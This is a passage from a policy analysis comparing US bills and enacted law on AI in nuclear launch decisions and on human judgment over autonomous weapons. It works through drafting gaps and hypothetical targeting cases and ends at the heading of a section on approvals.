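Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* in May of that year, and Representative Ted Lieu led the effort in the House. The bill would have denied federal money for using an autonomous weapon system "not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. It defined meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the time, location and manner of use. It took its definition of an autonomous weapon from Directive 3000.09 as it stood on the day of enactment, so the Pentagon could not have narrowed the ban later by rewriting the directive.

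The bill went further than its title by covering targeting, but it applied only to weapons. Software that recommends nuclear targets to a planner or interprets satellite data is not an autonomous weapon under the directive. A separate section stated that AI should not make any decision to launch, but this was a "sense of Congress", which has no legal force.

The bill died in committee on 3 January 2025, when that Congress ended, according to BillTrack50's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023). AGORA, a database of AI legislation, describes the bill in its entry *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) with the stock phrase "proposed and/or enacted", which could mislead readers into thinking the ban took effect.

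Markey proposed a milder version in July 2024 as an amendment to the defense authorization act. It would have made it US policy to require a person to take part in every action critical to "informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use (Congressional Record, 2024). Markey took this language almost word for word from the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy.

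Congress used different words in the act it passed that December. Section 1638, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three ways AI might do so: through the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, or the weakening of the principle that carrying out a president's decisions must require "positive human actions".

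The enacted text, Section 1638, omits the word "informing" from Markey's wording. Under his version, a critical warning that went from software to the president without any officer taking part would have violated national policy. Section 1638 has no such rule for the information a president receives. Its non-binding opening favours some uses of AI before a launch decision, including protecting early-warning networks and making planning more efficient in ways that might reduce collateral damage.

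In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the provision, called it the first US law on AI in nuclear weapons systems. Encode also wrote that the measure ensures final authorisation stays "firmly under human control". That claim is too strong, because the provision's wording, that AI "should not" compromise a principle, gives officials a standard to cite but doesn't forbid any particular system or attach any consequence to a breach.

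The executive branch's promise is still broader than the statute. Kimball notes that the United States told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop for both "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. But an administration can drop such a promise without Congress's approval. The State Department's 2023 political declaration on military AI originally included a similar commitment, but the current version does not.

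### Deciding to launch and carrying out the launch

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would replace the policy statement with a ban on the Pentagon using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The defense secretary could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons, but not the nuclear ban.

Slotkin's wording does not quite match her stated aim. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), a summary from her office, says the decision to launch "should remain solely with the Commander in Chief". But executing a launch ordinarily means carrying out a decision that somebody has already made. If software issued a launch order and human crews obeyed it, a literal reader could conclude that no AI had executed anything. Nobody proposes such an arrangement, and a court or Pentagon lawyer would probably read the bill in light of its purpose, but the text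 should not depend on that interpretation.

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would forbid the defense secretary from using autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon", except as another statute may provide. The exception adds little, because Congress can always override an earlier law with a later one. The bill exempts many systems from its review process, but not from the nuclear ban.

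The phrase "for the decision" could be read broadly, since a president who reads an AI-written threat assessment and then orders a strike has arguably used AI for the decision. On that reading, the bill would cover much of the warning and planning software that arms controllers worry about. The sponsors seem to have meant something narrower. Their memo on the bill, which Axios obtained and cited in *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), described the ban as stopping AI from "making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon". Pentagon lawyers would be the first to interpret the law, and they would have good reason to prefer the narrow reading, since Strategic Command calls AI integral to its mission.

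The Senate Armed Services Committee based its June draft of the authorization act largely on the Coons-Reed bill. According to Liang, the committee's version bars the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The word "detonation" matters for a weapon that a person launches but that later autonomously determines where or whether to explode, such as a long-range nuclear-armed drone. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, judges fully autonomous weapons of this kind to be highly risky.

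Liang describes the committee's ban as something Markey, Lieu and two other House members had sought in 2023. The two texts only partly overlap. The committee would restrict all AI and autonomy, while the 2023 bill restricted only autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. But the 2023 bill covered target selection by those weapons, while the committee's nuclear ban does not mention targets.

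Automatic retaliation shows why the difference between deciding and executing matters. Suppose a president approves, in advance, software that will fire missiles if it detects nuclear explosions on US soil and loses contact with the country's leaders. Under the committee's wording, a government lawyer could argue that the president made the decision and the software only found that the conditions had been met. An opposing lawyer would reply that judging whether they had been met is the decision. Slotkin's wording avoids this dispute because the software would plainly be executing a launch. NTI thinks states should avoid automated retaliation entirely. A law that covered both the decision and its execution would rule it out more securely than either text alone.

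### Nuclear targeting in Gillibrand's bill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* is the only one of these 2026 texts that expressly covers AI in nuclear targeting, but two of its sections seem to conflict over whether the Pentagon could ever use it. Under section 6, the Pentagon "may not" use AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon or to execute a launch or detonation. Section 3 lists the same uses among the high-consequence applications that the Pentagon may deploy with written approval from a senior official, such as an under secretary.

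Liang reported that Gillibrand's bill bans AI nuclear targeting, and the full text supports that reading. Section 3 sets a condition that every high-consequence application must meet, but it does not authorise uses that another section forbids. Section 6 exempts three kinds of AI use from all of the bill's bans: cyber defence, identifying specific threats to US forces, and uses to which the person concerned has consented. None of these amounts to choosing a nuclear target or launching a weapon. The nuclear ban has no waiver or approval route. Section 6's other exceptions apply only to the separate ban on autonomous weapons, as does the section 8 procedure that lets the Pentagon ask Congress to approve a particular weapon.

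The overlap is still careless drafting. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that Congress would not have required approval for something it had prohibited, so it must have expected to allow some AI targeting. One added sentence would end this argument by stating that approval under section 3 does not lift a ban in section 6.

A harder question is what counts as "selection". If a program ranks 500 possible targets and a planner accepts the first 50, the planner has formally selected them, but the program's ranking determined which 50. The more natural reading is that the Pentagon uses AI "for the selection of targets" whenever a planner picks from a list the AI has drawn up. One could argue that the ban doesn't cover recommendations, since the bill refers separately to "target recommendation" elsewhere, but the ban would then change little, because people already approve US nuclear war plans. Gillibrand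 could remove the doubt by adding the word "recommendation" to the ban.

The bill would also require senior approval for some software that it does not prohibit, including AI that supports lethal targeting. Its definition of a high-consequence application mentions "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications". But the list of categories that the defense secretary must designate does not include NC3 as a whole, so early-warning software would probably need approval only if the secretary chose to designate it.

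### What a launch ban leaves out

The table shows what limits each text places on AI at each of the five steps that lead to a nuclear launch. "No limit" means that the text's nuclear provisions neither forbid AI at that step nor require approval for it.

| Step | Markey-Lieu bill (2023, expired) | Section 1638 (2024, law) | Slotkin bill | Senate committee draft (June 2026) | Gillibrand bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
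| Sensing | No limit | No limit; favours AI to protect warning networks | No limit | No limit | No ban; approval if the secretary designates the use |
| Assessment | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit | No ban; approval if the secretary designates the use |
| Options | No funds for autonomous weapons that select targets without meaningful human control; planning software unaffected | No limit; favours AI in planning | No limit | No limit | Bans AI selection of nuclear targets; other targeting support needs approval |
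| Order | Non-binding view that AI should not decide | Assumes that the president decides | Not clearly covered | Bans AI for the decision | Not clearly covered |
| Execution | No funds for launch by an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control | Policy of "positive human actions" | Bans AI | Not clearly covered once a human has decided | Bans AI |

The binding limits are concentrated in the last two rows because the drafters wrote about deciding, launching and detonating. The evidence has already been through the first three steps by then. Under the narrow reading of the committee's draft, the Pentagon could use one model to interpret satellite data, another to write the threat assessment and a third to draft the strike options, and still comply with the nuclear ban as long as the president made the final choice. General rules on testing might cover some of this software, although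 the Coons-Reed bill exempts systems "that are not weapon systems" from its reviews.

The Arms Control Association identified this gap before any of the 2026 bills. Its *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argued that decision-support systems create new routes to nuclear escalation, and that none of the main efforts to reduce the risks of military AI dealt with them adequately. War on the Rocks argued more bluntly that preventing a "Skynet" scenario, in which AI seizes the arsenal, "does little to reduce the real risks" of a launch that nobody intended.

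Congress could extend the law to the earlier steps without banning any software. It could enact the executive branch's existing promise to keep a human in the loop, including the word "informing", so that a person would have to take part in every action critical to informing the president. The Pentagon would struggle to argue that this is unworkable, since the United States repeated the promise in 2026. The requirement would be weak unless the law also defined taking part, because an officer who forwards a computer's assessment without reading it is, in some sense, in the loop.

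### The ACA's firebreaks and other additions

That weakness is why Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. In his September editorial, he complains that it has "no agreed definitions, rules of the road, or accountability mechanisms". Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements to turn the broad political principle into operational safeguards. Kimball addresses his list of safeguards mainly to the nuclear-armed states as a group, but Congress could impose most of them on US forces alone.

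His first proposal, and the easiest to put into practice, is to keep AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. Engineers can build a warning system with no data link to the equipment that sends launch orders, and an inspector with the right clearance can check the wiring and network plans. Doing this now, while the Pentagon is modernising NC3, would cost less than separating the systems later. The Pentagon's plan to share networks between conventional and nuclear forces would make separation harder, since a shared network could create an unintended indirect path between the warning system and the launch equipment.

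Physical separation would stop a faulty model from triggering a launch by itself, but the model's errors could still mislead people, because warning information has to reach the president somehow. For example, an officer could read a false alert on a screen and repeat it over the telephone.

Kimball would also prohibit AI-assisted software from selecting targets, both for standing nuclear war plans and for "adaptive" strikes devised during a war. Gillibrand's bill shows that a legislator can write such a rule, but enforcing it would be difficult. If a model finds a missile silo in satellite images and a planner adds the silo to the target list, it is unclear whether AI helped select the target. A ban covering all intelligence work would be very broad, but if it covered only the final choice, planners could easily comply on paper. A workable rule would probably let AI locate and describe objects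 but forbid it to propose or rank them as nuclear targets. Only a few cleared officials could check compliance, because nuclear war plans are among the government's most closely guarded secrets.

The ACA's programme centres on firebreaks. Kimball wants them to be automatic and fail-safe, and to block escalation as well as nuclear use. Engineers know how to build a firebreak for a specific action, such as sending a launch message. Many US nuclear weapons already have electronic locks that stay shut without a code, and a command network could similarly reject any launch message that a human had not authenticated.

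Such a barrier has a military drawback. A nuclear force has to prevent every unauthorised launch but also carry out every valid order, even after an attack has damaged its communications. A barrier that blocks launches when it fails will sometimes block a valid order, and an enemy might try to trigger a failure deliberately. Engineers can reduce this risk with backup routes, but they must secure each one.

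A firebreak against escalation in general is much harder to build, because a conventional strike can lead to nuclear war without anyone touching a nuclear system. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could hit nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke retaliation, and writes that India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. A partial remedy would be to load a list of nuclear-related sites into conventional targeting software and require a senior commander's approval before a strike on any of them. This would work only for sites that US intelligence had correctly identified, and it wouldn't ensure that the commander thought carefully before approving a strike.

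Kimball also wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and how they limit the risks. Reports to Congress are feasible because the armed services committees already handle classified material. The Coons-Reed bill requires an annual report on its whole framework until 2037, and Gillibrand's requires annual briefings on high-consequence AI. Neither requires a complete inventory of AI in and around NC3, which would better help legislators find out whether software had begun to shape nuclear options.

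In his July speech, Kimball goes further and asks nuclear-armed states to report to an international group of government experts. Governments would resist giving a detailed account of how a warning model works, because it could help an enemy deceive the model. They could more easily publish the purposes for which they use AI and the steps at which a person must approve its output. Similarly, a December 2025 UN General Assembly resolution urges, but does not oblige, nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that keep AI-equipped nuclear command systems under human control.

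Independent audits would need auditors with high security clearances and a standard to audit against. The Government Accountability Office could probably supply the auditors, but the standard does not exist yet, which is a reason to define the firebreaks first. Auditors could then confirm that warning software has no link to launch systems, that operators can explain what a model does, and that there is a record of who approved what.

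An audit could not establish that the whole system would work in a nuclear crisis. Shanahan thinks even exercises and wargames, though crucial, are not enough to establish this. A clean audit would therefore show that the safeguards were in place, but it would not prove that AI in nuclear command was safe.

### Is a narrow ban worth passing, and would a wider one do harm?

The obvious objection to a launch ban is that the Pentagon does not intend to let AI launch nuclear weapons. Successive administrations have promised to keep a human in the loop, and Strategic Command has repeated the promise to Congress. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to give machines control of a nuclear launch, now or later. The article attributes the danger to arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines, none of which a launch ban would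 address.

If that is right, the military gives up almost nothing under the ban, which may help explain why the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The ban still has some value as a safeguard, because a president can drop a policy promise alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute. A future government under severe pressure might also find automatic retaliation more attractive than today's officials do.

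Congress should therefore pass the ban, but it should not expect the ban to reduce risk much right away. The political danger is that members may vote for an easy prohibition and then regard the problem of AI and nuclear weapons as settled.

Supporters of military AI object that wider bans could block tools that make nuclear forces safer. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes opportunities in planning, predictive maintenance, and nuclear surety, the work of keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. Some arms control advocates also accept AI in early warning. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has published a call for nuclear powers to introduce it responsibly because the stakes are "far too high" to get it wrong.

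This is a good argument against banning AI throughout NC3, but neither Gillibrand nor Kimball proposes that. Gillibrand's bill expressly allows AI for cyber defence and for some warnings of threats to US forces, and Kimball would allow warning software but keep it away from launch authority. The argument applies better to the Coons-Reed phrase "for the decision", which could be read to ban a useful warning tool by accident. Replacing "for" with "to make" would protect such tools, but it would also confirm that the ban did not cover them.

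A ban on AI targeting could block advice that would save civilian lives. Suppose a program finds that a smaller warhead could destroy a bunker planners have already chosen and would kill fewer people nearby. Gillibrand's bill would seem to allow that advice because the target stays the same, but it would forbid the program from suggesting a different bunker farther from any city. Planners have months in peacetime to examine such a suggestion and reject it if the reasoning is bad, but they might have only minutes in a war, the situation Kimball describes when he warns of "adaptive targeting". He would ban AI target selection in both settings. Congress could instead forbid it during a crisis and allow it in peacetime planning with senior approval, which would keep most of the benefit and remove the most dangerous use.

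## The requirement of human judgment over autonomous weapons

The sponsors of the 2026 bills treat conventional autonomous weapons more leniently than nuclear launch. Only Gillibrand starts from a ban. The other sponsors would let the Pentagon build and use weapons that choose their own targets as long as people keep enough say over the use of force, but they disagree about how to define "enough" in law.

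### The competing standards

Slotkin's bill would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to apply lethal force with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". Most of the phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, but "supervision" is new and happens while the weapon is operating, whereas a commander can exercise judgment before launch. But "appropriate" applies to both nouns, so the Pentagon could argue that the appropriate amount of supervision for a particular weapon is none. The bill defines neither "appropriate" nor "autonomous weapon system". The Office of Sen. Slotkin says the bill ensures that humans authorise "when and how" these weapons fire, which is clearer than the bill's wording.

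For other uses of AI in autonomous weapons, Slotkin would require compliance with the directive "dated January 25, 2023", so the Pentagon could not loosen those rules through the rewrite that Trump has ordered.

The Coons-Reed bill is the only one that tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment". It assigns a weapon to Level 1 if a malfunction would pose little or no risk to life, and to Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. The levels do not specify how much judgment anyone must exercise, and the bill requires no more of Level 2 operators than of Level 1 operators. The definition would be more useful if it attached a duty to each level, such as continuous supervision for Level 2.

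The Senate Armed Services Committee kept the directive's phrase and added a second standard. Liang reports that the committee's draft would require designs that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". That wording comes from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Kelly defines it as a person's ability to understand the weapon's operational context, supervise and stop the weapon, and ensure that its use complies with the law. Engineers can design for these abilities, but the definition covers only what a person is able to do, so a weapon could meet the standard even if its operator was not paying attention.

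Senator Adam Schiff drops "appropriate" altogether. Under his *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, the Pentagon must identify a "designated commander" for each engagement or class of engagements. This officer must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" and is accountable however much AI contributed to the attack. (The bill also forbids removing humans from actions critical to "informing and executing" presidential decisions, including nuclear ones, so it would enact the promise that Congress left out of Section 1638.)

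The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. In a large war, that could be a four-star general responsible for a whole region, who could not judge every attack by several hundred drones. The general could instead take responsibility for a "class of engagements", but the bill sets no limit on how broad a class may be. Naming the officer who decides to launch would make more sense, because that officer is likely to know more about the target.

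In the House, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs propose the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. It would make any use of force involving an autonomous weapon or "artificial intelligence-enabled system" subject to "human command responsibility". The Pentagon would have to identify who authorises, supervises and can end each use of force. Any decision to use such a system for an intentionally lethal purpose would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Oversight alone would meet this requirement, and it can mean watching a weapon that acts without approval. The bill therefore requires less than Beyer suggests in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), where he says a human decision-maker "always remains in the loop".

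For the first five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify every target with a second source "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". This is the most concrete rule about human judgment in any of the bills. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* describes the second source as "non-AI", but under the quoted wording an intelligence report written partly by AI would also qualify.

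Gillibrand's bill depends least on how the human judgment requirement is worded, because it would forbid the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or using autonomous weapons, with listed exceptions. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is only one of several conditions that an excepted weapon must meet. Any other autonomous weapon would need a vote of both chambers of Congress.

### What a weapon must let people do

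The sponsors also give their standards content by telling engineers what to build. The main design duties are:

- Operators can supervise the weapon during its mission (Kelly's bill and the committee's draft).
- Operators can stop an attack or switch the weapon off. The Coons-Reed bill requires this for weapons that show "unintended or illegal behavior".
- The weapon completes its attack within a set time and area, or else breaks off or asks for human input. Schiff adds a set list of potential targets, which the weapon may not expand without human authorisation.
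- The weapon tells its operators about its status. Schiff would include the quality of the data it is relying on, in real time or close to it.
- An uncrewed weapon that loses communications does not attack targets that an operator had not already selected (Schiff's bill only).

The limits on time and area probably do the most to help a commander exercise real judgment. An officer can predict fairly well what a weapon will meet over an empty stretch of desert in 20 minutes, but nobody can do that for a province with roads and villages over a whole day. However, none of the bills sets a maximum, so the Pentagon could comply by specifying a very large area and a very long time.

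The ability to stop an attack helps only if the operator notices a mistake in time. A drone that dives from a kilometre up at 50 metres per second hits the ground in 20 seconds. In that time the operator has to see the video, recognise, for example, that the target is an ambulance, and get a stop command to the drone.

Schiff's rule on lost communications would reduce military effectiveness the most. Armies want autonomy partly because enemies jam radio links, and a weapon that can finish its mission alone is much harder to defeat. Under the rule, an enemy with a good jammer could stop such a weapon from finding new targets, though the weapon could still attack targets that a person had chosen before the link failed. This would protect civilians when no one could correct an error. Kelly's bill instead calls for a fail-safe that allows manual control when an enemy jams the weapon. This could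 work for a gun on a crewed ship, but not for a drone that no signal can reach.

Kelly allows for such cases by qualifying the duties. All of them apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the duties on supervision, intervention and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". The second qualifier is circular. If engineers leave out the radio link, supervision is no longer appropriate given the design, and the duty to supervise no longer applies. Liang lists similar duties in the committee's version but mentions neither qualifier. If the draft does lack them, it is much stronger than Kelly's bill.

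### What the bills exclude

All the bills exempt weapons that must act faster than people can. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds, and a crew that had to approve each shot would often respond too late. The bills define this exemption and others differently.

| Category | Slotkin | Coons-Reed | Schiff | Gillibrand | Beyer-Barrett-Jacobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
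| Semi-autonomous weapons | Outside the ban | Not covered as weapons, though AI inside them may be | Covered if they use AI to propose, rank or attack targets | Allowed after certification, if they have no autonomous mode | Covered if they count as "AI-enabled", which the bill does not define |
| Missile and rocket defence | Usually outside the ban, since shooting down a missile rarely kills anyone | Excluded from the duties and reviews if supervised and aimed at equipment | Excluded if there is no time to approve each shot and no foreseeable death or serious injury | Allowed after certification for supervised local defence, and for intercepting surface-to-air missiles | Excluded, with or without supervision |
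| Non-lethal systems | Outside the ban, but must follow the 2023 directive | Unarmed platforms and non-lethal cyber tools excluded | Unarmed platforms and all cyber tools excluded | Non-kinetic weapons, such as jammers, allowed against equipment after certification | Covered, but the rule on oversight or approval applies only to "intentionally lethal" uses |

Small differences in wording can change which weapons a law covers. Like the directive, most of the bills define an autonomous weapon as one that can select *and* engage targets without further human input. Schiff's definition covers a weapon that can identify, select *or* engage them. A homing missile engages its target by itself after a pilot has chosen the target, so it could be both autonomous and semi-autonomous under his bill. This overlap matters less because most of Schiff's design duties apply to both kinds.

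Schiff's exclusion for defensive systems appears to contain a drafting error. The first part covers systems used only against incoming munitions, rockets and missiles, and the second covers "unmanned aircraft systems". Schiff presumably meant defences *against* drones, but as printed the exclusion could apply to the drones themselves if they met its conditions on time and foreseeable harm. The directive exempts supervised base and ship defences from senior review, but Schiff would withdraw that exemption where the weapon's firing zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure.

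Gillibrand's bill allows supervised defensive weapons to fire at "materiel targets". The term excludes individuals, but the bill defines it to include military vehicles, ships and aircraft, which often have people inside them. A base-defense weapon could therefore select and shoot down a crewed aircraft without breaking the ban. The bill also lists semi-autonomous weapons as an exception to the ban, although they are not autonomous, and requires the defense secretary to certify every weapon that falls under an exception. Read literally, the bill would require the secretary to certify ordinary homing missiles.

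The exclusion in the Beyer bill may be the broadest. It covers US missile defence and any defensive system designed to engage "missiles, munitions, or other weapons" used against US forces. An enemy artillery piece is a weapon, so the Pentagon could claim the exclusion for a system that automatically fires back at the gun and kills its crew.

### First case: a munition that picks its own target

A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose an officer sends one to search a valley of ten square kilometres for 30 minutes and destroy any enemy tank of a particular model. An operator can watch its video and call it off. After ten minutes, enemy jamming cuts the link, but the munition keeps searching, finds a tank and attacks it, killing the crew.

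Under Slotkin's bill, the outcome depends on the meaning of "appropriate". Pentagon lawyers would argue that the officer exercised judgment by choosing the valley, the time and the model of tank, and that the operator supervised the munition for as long as possible. A critic would reply that nobody was supervising the munition when it selected its target. The bill's text does not resolve this disagreement. The committee's draft would lead to the same argument, although its requirement for fail-safe mechanisms might lead the Pentagon to buy munitions that stop searching when they lose contact.

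Schiff's bill would allow the mission at first, because the munition had limits on time, area and targets. The bill's rule on lost communications then seems to require the munition to stop searching after ten minutes, since no one had selected an individual tank. But the same sentence refers to "specific types of targets" that an operator has previously selected. The Pentagon could argue that choosing the tank model in advance was enough.

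Gillibrand's bill is the clearest on this case. The Pentagon could not use the munition without Congress's approval, because it is autonomous and is not defending a base or a ship. Using it without approval would be illegal even if the officer had picked out one particular column of tanks, because the bill's exception for semi-autonomous weapons does not cover a weapon that also has an autonomous mode. The Pentagon could comply by deleting that mode from the software, but a later update could restore it.

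The Beyer bill could be nearly as strict for its first five years. The operator's oversight would probably satisfy the rule on lethal uses. But a commander or operator must also verify "any target of such system" with a second source, and nobody could verify a tank that the munition found while out of contact. Read literally, this requirement temporarily bans such weapons from finding and attacking targets on their own. The Pentagon would probably answer that the target was the group of tanks scouts had reported before launch.

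### Second case: a target list approved in seconds

Suppose software combines drone video, intercepted calls and satellite images into a list of 200 buildings that it rates as enemy command posts. An officer looks at each entry for five seconds and approves them all in under 17 minutes. Aircrews then bomb the buildings. A person selected every target, so the attack involved no autonomous weapon.

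Slotkin's limit on lethal force does not apply to this case, because it covers only autonomous weapons. Schiff's bill probably does not apply either. It covers weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets, but it excludes systems that are not weapons and those whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets. One could argue that the software, the aircraft and the bombs together form one semi-autonomous weapon, and that rating buildings goes beyond identifying them. Congress should not let such an important question depend on that argument.

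The Coons-Reed bill is unclear about whether it covers targeting software. It applies to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which suggests that it does. But it also includes "systems that are not weapon systems" in a list of exempt "autonomous weapon systems", so lawyers could disagree about whether the exemption reaches ordinary software. Even if the bill does cover targeting software, its risk levels fit such software badly, because the definition of Level 2 does not mention killing the wrong people. An AI capability counts as Level 2 if it uses protected personal or medical data, or if its failure would severely affect the Pentagon's ability to carry out the mission.

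Gillibrand's bill deals most directly with AI that recommends targets for lethal operations, which it treats as a high-consequence application requiring senior approval. AI may support a decision to use force but "may not substitute for accountable human judgment". The person responsible must have enough training, the practical ability to override the system and, where technically feasible, enough information to understand its recommendations. An officer who approves a building as a target every five seconds is arguably letting the software substitute for judgment. But the bill sets no minimum time or evidence for each target, so the Pentagon could reply that the officer was trained, informed and free to say no.

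Responsible Statecraft reported that US forces struck at least 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. At five seconds each, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in under an hour and a half. At 20 minutes each, the work would take about 333 hours, which 42 officers could complete in a day by working eight-hour shifts. A military that can fly hundreds of strikes in a day can probably find 42 trained reviewers. A law could therefore require careful review without making a large air campaign impossible, unless the military insists that a single commander personally approve every target.

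People would miss some mistakes even with more time. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a missile attack in Iran that hit a school and killed 175 people, mostly girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed old information in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016 at the latest. According to Baker, "People failed to update a database", and others had built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal.

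Baker's account shows a weakness in the Beyer bill. If "AI-enabled system" includes targeting software, an officer would have to check each target against a second source that AI had not wholly generated. An old database compiled by people would meet that requirement but would have confirmed the error. The check would be more useful if the bill also required the second source to be recent and independent of the first. *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), an article on the bill in Small Wars Journal, argues that the answer "cannot be reduced to who clicks last". The school strike supports this, since a careful officer with bad data could have approved it too.

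The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would direct the Pentagon to update its rules for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, including by revising Directive 3000.09. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, these systems include those used for operational planning, target development and "weaponeering", the matching of weapons to targets.

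Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute think tank told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that a conventional planning staff includes people with different expertise who check one another, but that it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its decision. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, also thought Congress should oversee the tools, but warned that it would be difficult to loosen restrictions quickly enough as AI improves.

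The House text covers more than the Senate's weapons rules but sets a weaker standard. The updated policy would have to include requirements for "human involvement", and the Pentagon would decide what they are. Liang describes the House version as less specific and more deferential to the department. Congress could combine the two by applying the Senate committee's standard to the House committee's list of software, so that an officer approving AI-made targets would have to be able to understand and reject them.

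### "Appropriate" and "meaningful"

Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who has written a book on automated warfare, told Responsible Statecraft that leaving the word "appropriate" undefined is a "loophole that's likely to render the proposed legislation meaningless". Liang agrees that the standard "has lacked a clear definition", but notes that the Senate committee elaborates on it through its design duties.

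The US government has defended the flexibility of the word since at least 2018, when it argued in a paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, setting or function. As the two cases above show, requiring a person to approve each shot would be sensible for bombing buildings but disastrous for defending a ship. Slotkin, whose bill uses the word, has said she wants limits that are "reasonable and not overly dictatorial".

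This is a fair defence of a flexible standard. Laws often use one, such as the duty to take "reasonable care", and courts define it over thousands of cases. But "appropriate levels of human judgment" is unlikely to develop that way. Courts rarely review how the military chooses targets, and many of the facts would be secret. The Pentagon's own lawyers would decide most cases, usually out of public view. González is right that the word "appropriate" gives the department wide discretion. Calling it "meaningless" goes too far, because a weapon with no limits on time or area and no means of stopping it would be hard to defend under any reading, and the design duties would rule it out more directly.

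Other language in the committee's draft could weaken the standard. Liang reports that the draft largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Lawyers often interpret a vague term in light of a law's stated purpose. If the purpose is to use as much autonomy as practicable, they may conclude that the appropriate level of human judgment is the lowest one that seems safe. The Coons-Reed bill, the main source of the committee's text, pairs the goal with "continuous and rigorous human oversight", but a commander under pressure to field weapons could still put the goal ahead of the oversight.

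The argument over wording stems from a disagreement about why human judgment matters. A memo on the Coons-Reed bill, quoted by Axios, describes human oversight and manual override as requirements "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". On this view, people are a safeguard against faulty machines and will become less necessary as the machines improve. Beyer holds that no machine should "ever" have the power to decide to kill a human being on its own, partly because no one can hold a machine accountable. Better test results could meet the memo's threshold without resolving Beyer's objection.

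Many campaigners and states prefer "meaningful human control", under which a person must understand and be able to govern each use of force. A coalition of faith leaders asked Congress in April to require it for AI-enabled weapons, according to Axios. "Meaningful" sets a firmer minimum than "appropriate" because it rules out zero control, which might be appropriate, but it is no more precise about how much control is enough. The announcement of the Beyer bill uses the two terms almost interchangeably, promising "meaningful human oversight" and "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its first two sentences, but neither phrase appears in the bill's operative text.

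If the definition of meaningful human control in Markey and Lieu's 2023 nuclear bill applied to conventional weapons, it would forbid the loitering munition, because no person selected the tank it hit. It would also forbid the Phalanx gun in automatic mode unless lawmakers added an exception. But it might well permit the list of 200 buildings, because the officer formally controlled the selection of each one.

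To deal with the list, a law would have to address what the officer knew and how long the officer had to think. Gillibrand's bill covers the first by requiring information about the system's recommendations. Schiff's bill touches on the second by providing that tests of a weapon "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. If Congress changed "may" to "must" and extended the tests to targeting software, testers could measure how often officers catch errors planted in a list and how much time they need.

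## Approvals, notices to Congress and waivers

The bills from Gillibrand, from Slotkin, and from Coons and Reed each give the Pentagon a way to use weapons or software that they otherwise restrict. Gillibrand's bill would require a vote of both chambers for most autonomous weapons. Slotkin's would let the defense secretary suspend its limits on such weapons and tell Congress afterwards. When Gillibrand's and Slotkin's bills appeared, arms control experts disagreed about whether the exceptions were strict enough. How strict they are depends largely on what happens if Congress does not act.

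### Approval inside the Pentagon

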